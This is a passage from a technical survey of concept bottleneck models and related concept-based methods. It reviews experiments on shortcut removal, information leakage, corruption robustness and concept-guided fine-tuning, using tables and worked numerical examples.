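Because the concepts have names, a person can read the list and remove those that describe the background. Bénard and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, with training images that all showed birds in their usual surroundings. Their predictor uses decision trees to fit a curve for each concept and adds the curves up, instead of giving each concept a single weight. It had selected bird concepts such as "duck-like body" from a list of 533 phrases, but also "harbor", "lake" and "tree". The table gives its accuracy.

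| Version | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selected concepts | 99.6% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 89.3% |
| Background concepts deleted, no retraining | 100.0% | 97.7% | 11.7% | 36.1% |
| Retrained on bird concepts only | 98.9% | 68.1% | 41.3% | 82.7% |
| Retrained on background concepts only | 99.1% | 47.6% | 23.2% | 90.0% |

Deleting concepts without retraining the model made it classify nearly every picture as a landbird. Suppose a picture needs a score above 2 to count as a waterbird, a duck-like body adds 1.5, and a lake adds 2. A duck on a lake scores 3.5. With "lake" deleted, it scores 1.5, and the model classifies it as a landbird because the cutoff was set when lakes still added to the score.

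Retraining on the bird concepts corrected this and raised accuracy in the worst group from 34.9% to 41.3%. That is still worse than guessing between two classes, although Bénard and colleagues conclude that bird concepts are enough for robust classification. CLIP's scores for the bird phrases may rise when the picture contains water, as the analysis by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar would predict.

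Deletion does more damage when a model depends on one concept. In another test by Bénard and colleagues, the training photographs of beds mostly contained cats, and the test photographs contained dogs. Deleting "cat" lowered a linear CBM's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero, but lowered the accuracy of the model with curves only from 87% to 82%.

Retraining on the same biased images can also bring the shortcut back under other names. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, deleted background concepts from a Waterbirds model and retrained it, and "bamboo" and "water" appeared among its top concepts. Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. The scores for "lake" and "forest" serve as a rough record of each image's background, so nobody has to label the images one by one. CBDebug then gives each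 image the weight

weight = frequency of its label and background together if labels were shuffled / actual frequency

Suppose the two classes are equally common and 95% of birds are in their usual place. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the images but would make up 25% after shuffling, so each of these images gets a weight of about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5%, so each of these gets a weight of 10. CBDebug also blends typical images with pictures of the deleted concepts, for example an image of a duck on a lake with a picture of bamboo.

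The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. PIP-Net's concepts are image patches, while the post-hoc CBM's are phrases scored by CLIP. Six people chose which concepts to delete, and a language model chose them in a separate run.

| Version | PIP-Net, people | Post-hoc CBM, people | Post-hoc CBM, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 13.9% | 2.5% |
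| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% | 38.0% |
| Deletion and reweighted retraining | 74.2% | 55.6% | 61.9% |
| Full CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% |

The language model's choices worked about as well as people's. For the post-hoc CBM, the order of the last two rows is unreliable because results varied across the six people's sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Most of that model's improvement came from reweighting, which also works on networks without a concept layer. The named concepts helped mainly by showing what to reweight against. Average accuracy can also fall. On the blond-hair task, CBDebug with a language model's choices raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

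### Allowing for unknown concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) discards any information that its listed concepts don't capture. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a random quarter of the CUB concepts, a plain CBM's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.5%, while a standard network's stayed at about 71%. Experts choosing the concepts can also leave out useful ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of a narrowed windpipe, which one network had learned to use as a sign of worsening chronic lung disease. Most doctors would probably not list it as a relevant feature.

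Wang and colleagues let a model learn features beyond the known concepts without also learning shortcuts. Suppose the severity of a disease is C + U, where C is a known concept and U an unknown one, and the scanner type S always equals C in training. Many rules fit the training data perfectly. The one with the smallest weights is 0.5C + 0.5S + U, which gives wrong predictions when S no longer equals C. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids S but also misses U. The first method of Wang and colleagues fits a CBM and then trains a second model on the remaining error. If U is unrelated to C and S, that error depends only on U, so using S would not help the second model predict it.

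This fails if the shortcut is correlated with the unknown concept. Their other method therefore trains on everything at once but penalizes the weights θ unequally:

penalty = ‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²)

Here θ_c are the weights on known concepts and θₓ the weights on all other features. In the example, a weight of 1 on C alone adds 1 to the penalty, a weight of 1 on S alone adds 2, and weights of 0.5 on both add about 1.21. Among equally accurate rules, the penalty therefore favours the one that uses C instead of S.

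They tested both methods on CUB, with the amount of visual noise in an image as the shortcut.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Standard network with concepts as extra inputs | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CBM plus a model of the remaining error | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Unequal penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

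Both methods were as accurate as the standard network when the shortcut was present and about 20 points more accurate when it was absent. They also beat the plain CBM by 2 to 3 points on clean images. Supplying the concepts as extra inputs gave much, but not all, of the protection, because nothing discouraged the network from also using the noise.

Conditions were favourable because Wang and colleagues had trained the concept encoder on images where noise was unrelated to species. A hospital with only one collection of X-rays would have to train its encoder on images that contain the shortcut.

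## Experiments on how concept layers fail under shift

In experiments, concept bottleneck models (CBMs) have failed under shift in two main ways. Common image damage can distort the concept scores, and many models pass the predictor information that the named concepts don't express.

### Corrupted images reorder the concepts

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three CBMs built on the same frozen CLIP network. The models get their concepts from different places:

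- LF-CBM uses written phrases.
- PCBM uses the same phrases for ImageNet. For the CUB bird photographs, it uses 112 attributes that people had labelled.
- DCBM uses pieces of training photographs. It groups similar pieces and takes one from each group as a concept, which a person can look at but which has no name.

The researchers fitted all three models on clean images and then corrupted the test images in ten ways at five levels of severity. Four of the corruptions came from ImageNet-C, and six imitated faults such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and dirt on the lens. The table compares clean images with their corrupted copies at the highest severity, averaged over the ten corruptions.

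| Model and data | Similarity of embeddings | Images with a new top concept | Rank correlation of concept scores | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 91% | 0.41 | 70% | 27% |
| LF-CBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 83% | 0.48 | 75% | 35% |
| PCBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 82% | 0.48 | 72% | 32% |
| DCBM, CUB | 0.73 | 100% | 0.20 | 76% | 16% |
| LF-CBM, CUB | 0.73 | 94% | 0.44 | 75% | 23% |
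| PCBM, CUB | 0.73 | 89% | 0.49 | 78% | 29% |

The cosine similarity (at most 1) between CLIP's embeddings of the clean and corrupted images stayed fairly high, but on average fewer than two of an image's five highest-scoring concepts stayed in the top five after corruption.

A shift too small to change most labels can still change which concept ranks highest. When a patch hid 2% of each ImageNet photograph, LF-CBM's accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72%, but its top concept changed in 48% of the images. LF-CBM has 4,589 concepts for ImageNet, and swaps between concepts with nearly the same meaning may explain some of these changes. They can't explain all of the instability, because PCBM has only 112 attributes for birds, and its top concept changed in 61% of the bird photographs under the same patch. Someone who reads the top concept as the reason for a prediction would therefore often get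 a different reason for the same bird after the patch was added.

### How a tiny change in a score alters the prediction

Each model standardizes its concept scores before the predictor uses them, by subtracting the concept's average score on clean images and dividing by the standard deviation. Before this step, DCBM applies a softmax across its 2,048 ImageNet concepts, which makes every score tiny and the differences between images even smaller.

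Zhang and colleagues traced the effect in a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. The top concept scored 0.00066 on the clean photograph and 0.00058 after random pixels went dead. That drop of 0.00008 is large relative to the concept's spread of about 0.00003, so its standardized score fell from 4.4 to 1.6. The evidence for "cockatoo" fell with it, and the model predicted "American egret", another white bird. Motion blur reordered the concepts just as visibly in the same photograph, but the remaining evidence was still enough for the model to predict "cockatoo".

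Dividing by a small spread magnifies useful differences as much as damage, so the division alone doesn't explain the error. The dead pixels did harm because they moved the score by nearly three times its usual variation between clean photographs. DCBM's concepts changed order the most, probably because of its softmax, but concepts in the other two models, which have no softmax, changed order almost as much.

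The softmax also makes the problem hard to detect with simple monitoring. Its outputs always add up to 1, and their overall size and evenness hardly changed even at the highest severity, so a monitor that tracked those quantities would have missed the problem.

### How much of the loss comes from the concept layer

Zhang and colleagues stress that the embedding keeps most of its direction, but a similarity of 0.72 is hard to interpret because CLIP's embeddings of unrelated photographs also have a similarity well above zero. A better check is a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from the embedding without using concepts. The next table gives accuracy at the middle severity and the gain from a remedy called pruning.

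| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Gain from pruning | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted | Gain from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | +1.3 | 75.8% | 35.1% | +9.5 |
| LF-CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | +1.1 | 75.1% | 39.7% | +3.2 |
| PCBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | +0.7 | 77.7% | 50.8% | +1.8 |
| CLIP without training on the task | 68.3% | 50.7% | – | 55.4% | 41.0% | – |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | – | 81.4% | 59.1% | – |

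The linear probe beat every CBM on both clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet, the probe lost 23 points of accuracy under corruption, about the same as the 22 to 25 points the CBMs lost. Most of that loss probably comes from damage to the embedding, which no concept layer could repair. On CUB, the probe lost 22 points and the CBMs lost between 27 and 41, so the concept layers seem to have made the loss worse. Of the three CBMs, PCBM lost the least. It was the only one with human-labelled bird attributes, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute its smaller loss to the labels.

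Pruning removes the least stable concepts. For each concept k, Zhang and colleagues computed

dₖ = average of |score on the corrupted image − score on the clean image|

over all ten corruptions and five severities. Most concepts moved little, while a minority moved several times as far. In DCBM, the stable concepts were large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones were thin, low-resolution slivers. The researchers kept the concepts with the lowest dₖ and retrained the predictor.

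Pruning raised every model's accuracy on corrupted images, whereas keeping a random selection of the same number of concepts always did worse than keeping the full set. Pruning lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.5 points, except for PCBM on CUB, which lost 1.6 points, nearly as much as the 1.8 it gained on corrupted images. All three models also gained accuracy on a corruption that the researchers had left out when ranking the concepts, so users needn't know the exact corruption in advance. But even after gaining 9.5 points on CUB, DCBM remains about 14 points below the linear probe. The tests cover only one CLIP network and only artificial corruptions.

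### Leakage: what else the concept scores contain

Suppose crows and blackbirds both have black wings, and an encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 99% for crows and 91% for blackbirds. A reader would take both scores to mean that the bird has black wings, but the predictor can use the difference to tell the birds apart. This is called leakage, where information about the label reaches the prediction through the concept layer without being part of the concept's meaning. Formally, a concept score Ĉ leaks if it contains more information about the label Y than the true concept C does, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

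Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage arises because training rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. They propose an extra penalty that pulls each internal score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The scores for crows and blackbirds would both be pulled towards 3, so the difference between them would shrink. A simpler remedy is to round every score to "present" or "absent".

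Other models leak by design. A hybrid CBM adds unnamed features alongside the concepts, and a concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with many numbers instead of a single one. These side channels raise accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured leakage by training linear probes to predict the species from different parts of a finished model. They used both the usual concept labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, and each photograph's original labels, which came from a single online worker.

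| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on internal embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, by species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, by species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, by photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM, by photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

With labels for each photograph, the CEM was 15 points more accurate than a probe on its concept scores. A probe on its embedding was as accurate as the CEM, so the information missing from the scores was in the side channel. Rounding the scores lowered the first probe's accuracy by another 13 points, which suggests that the scores also leaked information.

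For comparison, the best classifier given the true concept labels for each photograph identified only 37.5% of the birds. Those labels contain mistakes, so a model without leakage might do somewhat better. When concepts are labeled by species instead, each species has its own combination of concepts, so a model that recognizes the species can predict all its concepts without detecting them in the photograph. This may not count as leakage under the formal definition, because the true concept labels already identify the species.

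Saralajew and colleagues also tested whether concept scores depend on the right part of the bird. When they blurred the part that a concept describes, the CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. In another model, each score could draw on only a small patch of the image, but when the model was trained on species-level labels, its scores for wing, body and tail concepts often depended on the head. Such scores could easily go wrong where heads look different, though these tests didn't involve a new environment.

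### Leakage poisoning

A concept bottleneck should let an expert help when an image is damaged but still readable, as with a noisy X-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that side channels can prevent this, a failure they call leakage poisoning.

Suppose a model recognizes a species when 4 × black bill + r exceeds 2, where r comes from a side channel and stays between −1 and 1 on clean photographs. On those photographs, setting "black bill" to 1 gives a score of at least 3, so the model always recognizes the species. If noise drives r to −5, the corrected score is −1 and the model still misses the bird, because correcting the concept doesn't change r, which is now out of distribution.

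An ordinary CBM avoids this problem because each correction replaces a score with a constant. Once an expert has corrected every concept, the predictor receives the same input whether the photograph was clean or noisy, and in the experiments its accuracy was the same for both. A CEM computes two embeddings from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only chooses between them. The noise still affects both embeddings, and the CEM remained significantly less accurate on noisy photographs even after every concept had been corrected.

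The researchers' remedy, MixCEM, splits each embedding into a fixed part g, which is the same for every image, and a side channel r(x), which depends on the image x:

embedding = g + (1 − H(p)) × r(x)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. The side channel keeps 92% of its strength at p = 99% and 12% at 70%, and it disappears at 50%. This design relies on the finding that concept predictions were less certain on noisy images. Training also includes a loss computed from the true concepts and the fixed parts alone, and randomly switches side channels off, so the predictor learns to predict without them.

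On clean photographs with only a quarter of the CUB concepts, MixCEM was as accurate as a CEM (74.5% against 74.4%) and far more accurate than an ordinary CBM. Its advantage over the CEM appeared on noisy images, once experts corrected concepts. On an animal dataset with a tenth of its concepts, the improvement reached about 48%. Because MixCEM has extra information, it should also do at least as well as a classifier given only the corrected concepts. It usually did on noisy images, but fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of celebrity faces, where the concept labels were unreliable. It also did better than other models with side channels under blur, lower resolution and a change from handwritten digits to colour photographs of digits.

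MixCEM makes corrections work better, but it doesn't make the model robust without them. On the reduced CUB task with no corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels lowered its accuracy from about 74% to 29.7%, and a CEM's from about 74% to 24.1%. MixCEM also works only if uncertainty rises when the input is unfamiliar. A shortcut can leave a network confident in a wrong concept, and MixCEM would then keep the side channel nearly at full strength. This may be one reason it did worse than a probabilistic CBM on the shuffled backgrounds of TravelingBirds.

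### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists for real tasks are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be worth using. The better aim is "benign leakage", which has two conditions:

1. Sufficiency: the side channel contains the information about the label that the concepts lack.
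2. Localization: the information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the representation, where a correction can change it.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's error with every concept set to its true value. In the main example, a hybrid CBM with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed features was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a CBM with the same 22 concepts and little leakage. The hybrid also responded better to corrections. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.937 for the hybrid and 0.939 for the other.

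The hybrid model also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the CBM. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 for two CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched.

This is a good argument that leakage can be worth having on familiar data, but it has little bearing on distribution shift. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but treats this as a general weakness of neural networks and doesn't try to rebut it. The tests wouldn't reveal whether the 500 unnamed features include the colour of the water.

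Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied within months with *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, which proved that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. For any tolerance ε and any amount M, they constructed a case where localization holds exactly, sufficiency holds to within ε, and correcting the concepts raises the expected loss by more than M. This doesn't show that large harm is likely. The construction uses rare concept errors whose correction increases the loss enormously, which is possible because squared loss has no upper limit. Correcting rare errors can't lower a classifier's accuracy by much, because a correction changes nothing when the concept was already right.

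A correction can do harm because the predictor has learned to work with the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the encoder often labels black bills as yellow in deep shade, and the side channel records the shade. The predictor may learn that "yellow bill" plus shade means a black-billed cuckoo. When an expert changes "yellow" to "black", the correction itself creates a distribution shift, because the new combination was rare in training.

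Experts are also unlikely to check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model's measured loss was at some point higher than before any correction. The increases were small. The largest in each order averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did in a model trained without Espinosa Zarlenga's loss.

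They then added a penalty for every case in training where one more correction made the prediction worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This cut the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average largest increase to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the concept list omitted more of the information relevant to the label, which is also when a side channel is most useful. Both sides now accept some leakage and disagree mainly about how to control it. Neither side tested its remedy on shifted images, so the leakage-poisoning experiments remain the more relevant evidence for robustness.

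### Some concepts transfer better than others

A concept layer can also fail for one concept and hold up for another. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) describes a small network that finds the objects in a scene and predicts properties such as shape, colour and size. The researchers trained it on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with plain cubes, spheres and cylinders, then moved it to CLEVR-Tex, where the objects have textured surfaces.

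In this study, networks mostly failed in a new setting without retraining, so the results describe what they could learn after further training on the new scenes. When a network moved from plain scenes to textured ones, accuracy after this training reached 91% for shape and 98.5% for size, but only 22% for colour. From textured scenes to plain ones, it was about 90% for every concept. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a model needs training on varied surfaces to learn a robust concept of colour.

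Colour may be harder than shape for this network to learn. On the original plain scenes, with concept labels for 1% of the images, it got colour right 21.8% of the time and shape 71.4%. With labels for all the images, it got colour right 91.4% of the time and shape 93.1%. Colour's need for more labelled data could therefore partly explain the failure on textured scenes.

The network's accuracy averages about 71% over the three concepts, but if its errors were independent, it would get all three right for only about 20% of the textured objects.

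More concept labels don't always help in a new environment either. Tiwari and colleagues trained the same kind of network on one collection of skin photographs and tested, without retraining, how well it told malignant lesions from benign ones in another. As the share of training images with concept labels rose from 1% to 75%, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 89.7% on the original collection but fell from 74.7% to 66.2% on the new one. With 1% of the labels, the network was more accurate on the new collection than on the original, so the two probably differ in difficulty or in their mix of diagnoses. This kind of network led DINOv2, Meta's general-purpose image network, by 5 points with 1% of the labels, but had no lead with 15%.

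## Experiments that shape internal representations around concepts

A concept bottleneck controls what information reaches the predictor. Other methods try to organize a network's internal representation around concepts that still apply in new conditions, without imposing a bottleneck. These methods are most likely to work if such concepts exist in the world for any learner to find, rather than being peculiar to one network's training data.

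### Do different learners find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, is that they largely do. It combines three claims. Most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. That information matches the concepts people use every day. And a wide range of learners, including neural networks, will discover it. A litre of air, for example, contains more than 10²² molecules, but anyone who wants to predict how hard it will push on a piston needs little more than its temperature and pressure. In symbols, f(X) is a sufficient summary of a system X for predicting a distant variable Z if

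P(Z | X) = P(Z | f(X))

The hypothesis requires the summary f(X) to be small and to work for many different Z. Learning f would then be efficient for any learner that has to predict many things, whatever its design.

The evidence for convergence is partial. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) cites studies that recovered some of the same concepts from different language models, but also one in which the finer concepts depended on the text researchers used to search for them. A more basic objection is that the best summary depends on its purpose. A botanist counts a tomato as a berry and a cook counts it as a vegetable, and each is right for the predictions they need to make.

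Convergence wouldn't guarantee robustness either, because learners can converge on the same shortcut. The SpuriVerse tests suggested that vision-language models from different companies already share many shortcuts.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, takes a different view and calls the problem concept extrapolation. A concept learned in a narrow setting usually has several possible extensions that agree on every training example but disagree elsewhere. Armstrong argues that a system has to extend its concepts deliberately, by noticing where the possible extensions disagree and finding out which one people mean. Suppose every smiling face in a training set has the word "happy" printed on it, and every other face has the word "sad". A classifier could learn to detect either the expression or the word. Unlabelled pictures in which the two conflict would reveal the ambiguity, and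 a person could then resolve it by answering one question.

The two ideas are compatible. If natural abstractions exist, the list of plausible extensions may be short and include the one people have in mind, but the training labels still don't determine which one that is.

### Matching human judgements of similarity

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that networks trained to classify, to match captions or to learn from unlabelled images had quite dissimilar representations of photographs. If convergence were strong, these representations should have been similar without any help. Most of the networks captured fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, much better than broad ones, such as between animals and plants. One classifier placed lizards near some plants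 and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

To teach the networks the broad distinctions, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a test in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Take SigLIP, a large network trained on images and text, and fit a linear adjustment to its representation so that it predicts people's choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. This adjusted network is the teacher.
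2. Sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters with the teacher, then draw triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. Have the teacher give each pair in a triplet a probability of being the most similar pair.
4. Fine-tune other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The student's loss on a triplet is

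loss = Σ p × ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over the three pairs, p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives similarities of 2 for dog and fish, 0 for dog and banana, and 0 for fish and banana. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 79%, 11% and 11%. A student that groups the yellow fish with the banana, with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, has a loss of about 0.83. A student that agrees with the teacher has a loss of zero.

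The researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people to test the result. The table gives the share of triplets on which the networks agreed with the majority of people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of triplet | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
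| Distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on broad categories, where the weakest network had scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The student networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

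Performance under distribution shift improved too. Accuracy rose for every network on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a category such as "dog" contains different breeds in training and testing. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them. When the networks had only one labelled example of each class to learn from, performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons.

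These gains compare each student with its own earlier version, so they don't isolate the effect of human concepts. The students also received more training on ImageNet photographs and learned from a powerful teacher, either of which might help by itself. Isolating the effect would require a comparison with a student trained the same way by a version of the teacher that wasn't adjusted to human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained an unaligned comparison model, and where it disagreed with the aligned one, every participant in a follow-up study agreed more often with the aligned model. The human data therefore changed what the network treats as similar. We could credit that data with the robustness gains only if the aligned model also beat the unaligned one on BREEDS and ImageNet-A. BREEDS is also a favourable test, because it rewards the same broad groupings that the teacher supplied.

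### Telling a network where to look

A more direct approach is to specify which parts of a picture the network should use. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) did this for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. A language model listed visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model marked the patches of each training picture that showed any of them. The researchers also computed a relevance map, which estimates how much each patch contributed to the network's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

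Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned the network on only 1,500 pictures, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, using a combination of three losses. The first is the average of −ln(relevance) over the concept patches, which is high when their relevance is low. The second is the average of −ln(1 − relevance) over all other patches. A background patch with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged, while one with a relevance of 0.1 adds only 0.1. The third loss encourages the network to stay confident in its own predictions. Without it, the relevance maps improved but accuracy fell.

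They also ran the most important control, replacing the concept masks with masks of the whole object. The table gives accuracy for one network, ViT-B.

| Test set | Original | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and backgrounds) | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R (art and cartoons) | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
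| Sketches | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |

Object masks alone gave between two thirds and nine tenths of the improvement on the four shifted sets. Most of the benefit therefore came from extra supervision about where the object was, not about concepts. The remaining advantage of concept masks is small enough to be doubtful. On ImageNet-A it is 1.9 points, but in another comparison Elisha and colleagues report 24.1% for the concept method with the same network, which would erase that advantage.

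The same comparison also included runs with each loss removed in turn. Without the loss that rewards attention to concept patches, accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed at 24.1%. Without the loss that penalizes attention elsewhere, it fell to 19.1%. On ImageNet-R, the reward for attending to concepts mattered more. A further control would replace the concept mask with random parts of the object that cover the same area. If these worked as well, the names of the parts would not matter.

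The improvement extended beyond the classes used in fine-tuning. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 7.3 points for the 500 classes with masks and by 8.0 points for the others, so the networks hadn't only memorized where to look for particular animals. But when a language model chooses the relevant concepts, they can include the surroundings. Elisha and colleagues consider water a legitimate sign of a duck, and a mask that included water would strengthen the shortcut that Waterbirds was designed to expose.

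### Fine-tuning with descriptions of each class

Fine-tuning CLIP on a particular task usually raises its accuracy on familiar data but erodes some of its robustness. *Dual Risk Minimization*, by Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), uses written descriptions to decide which of CLIP's features to protect. Its starting point is a constrained problem: minimize the average loss on the training data while keeping the loss in the worst possible environment below some limit. Li and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss, because most environments are unknown. They argue that a model does well in the worst case if it relies only on the features that define a class, and so they minimize

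ordinary loss + λ × loss against soft labels

where the soft labels estimate what one could conclude from the defining features alone. This substitution is plausible but not proved.

The soft labels come from the original CLIP. GPT-4 describes each class by its appearance and leaves out its surroundings, so the description of a cougar mentions the animal's size, tawny coat, muscular body and small head. CLIP then scores how well each training picture matches the description of its class. The raw scores are hard to compare between classes, so Li and colleagues rescale them within each class from 0 to 1. If the raw scores for cougar pictures run from 2 to 10, a picture with a score of 8 gets a 75% probability of "cougar", and the remaining 25% is split among other species according to how well their descriptions match the picture. A blurred or half-hidden cougar gets a less certain label than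 a clear one.

CLIP seems to match the descriptions to the object. In 19,097 pictures from another collection, removing the background weakened CLIP's match with the class name by 31% and with the description by 10%. Removing the object weakened the match with the class name by 2% and with the description by 56%. A prompt such as "an image of balance beam" evidently matches a gymnasium almost as well as it matches the beam.

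On the camera-trap pictures from WILDS, Li and colleagues varied the parts of the method separately. The scores count every species equally.

| Training of a large CLIP network | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only, class names | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| Ordinary loss only, descriptions | 56.9 | 43.4 |
| Two losses, true labels in both | 57.3 | 45.1 |
| Two losses, soft labels from class names | 54.4 | 45.1 |
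| Two losses, soft labels from descriptions | 61.8 | 49.2 |

The full method gained 7.3 points at new sites. Adding a second loss without description-based soft labels gave 3.2 of those points, and using the descriptions in the soft labels gave the other 4.1. This is better evidence that concepts contribute than the object-mask comparison provides. Concepts may also account for some of the 3.2 points, because every version with two losses used the descriptions as prompts for part of the model.

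The descriptions may not have to be accurate. In tests with a smaller CLIP network, descriptions from GPT-4 raised the score at new sites from 35.6 to 40.0. Those from Llama-3 8B, a much weaker language model that got the colours of some animals wrong, raised it to 39.2. Shuffling the descriptions between species would show how much their meaning matters. GPT-4 also gave inaccurate descriptions of eye diseases and breast tissue, so the method may offer little in medicine, where many of the most serious shifts occur.

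### Concept directions in language models

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. If v is such a direction, with length 1, and h is an activation, then the product v·h measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can also change the model's behaviour by replacing h with

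h + (a − v·h)v

which sets the concept's strength to a and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

To find a concept's direction in a model's activations, researchers collect texts with and without the concept. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. Logistic regression instead finds the direction that best predicts which group a text belongs to. Either method can pick up a shortcut. Suppose plural subjects have the value +1 on one axis and singular subjects −1, while complicated sentences have +2 on another axis and simple ones −2. If 95% of plural subjects occur in complicated sentences and 95% of singular subjects in simple ones, the difference in means is (2, 3.6), which points mostly along the axis for sentence type. A plural subject in a simple sentence, at (1, −2), then gets a negative score along this direction, so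 the method misclassifies it as singular.

### A shared direction and a separate one for each context

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* that this can also fail because the model represents the same concept differently in different contexts. Suppose the centres for plural and singular subjects are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in simple sentences but at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in complicated ones, with random variation of standard deviation 1 along each axis. The first axis is invariant, and a classifier that uses it alone is correct 84% of the time in both contexts. A classifier that uses the best direction for each context is correct 92% of the time, because it also uses information about the concept from the second axis, which is lost when the classifier is limited to one invariant direction.

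Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns one shared direction w₀ and an additional direction for each environment z. It removes from the additional direction any part that is parallel to w₀, leaving a residual rₑ that is perpendicular to it, and rescales both to length 1. The score for an example from environment e is

score = w₀·h + rₑ·h + b

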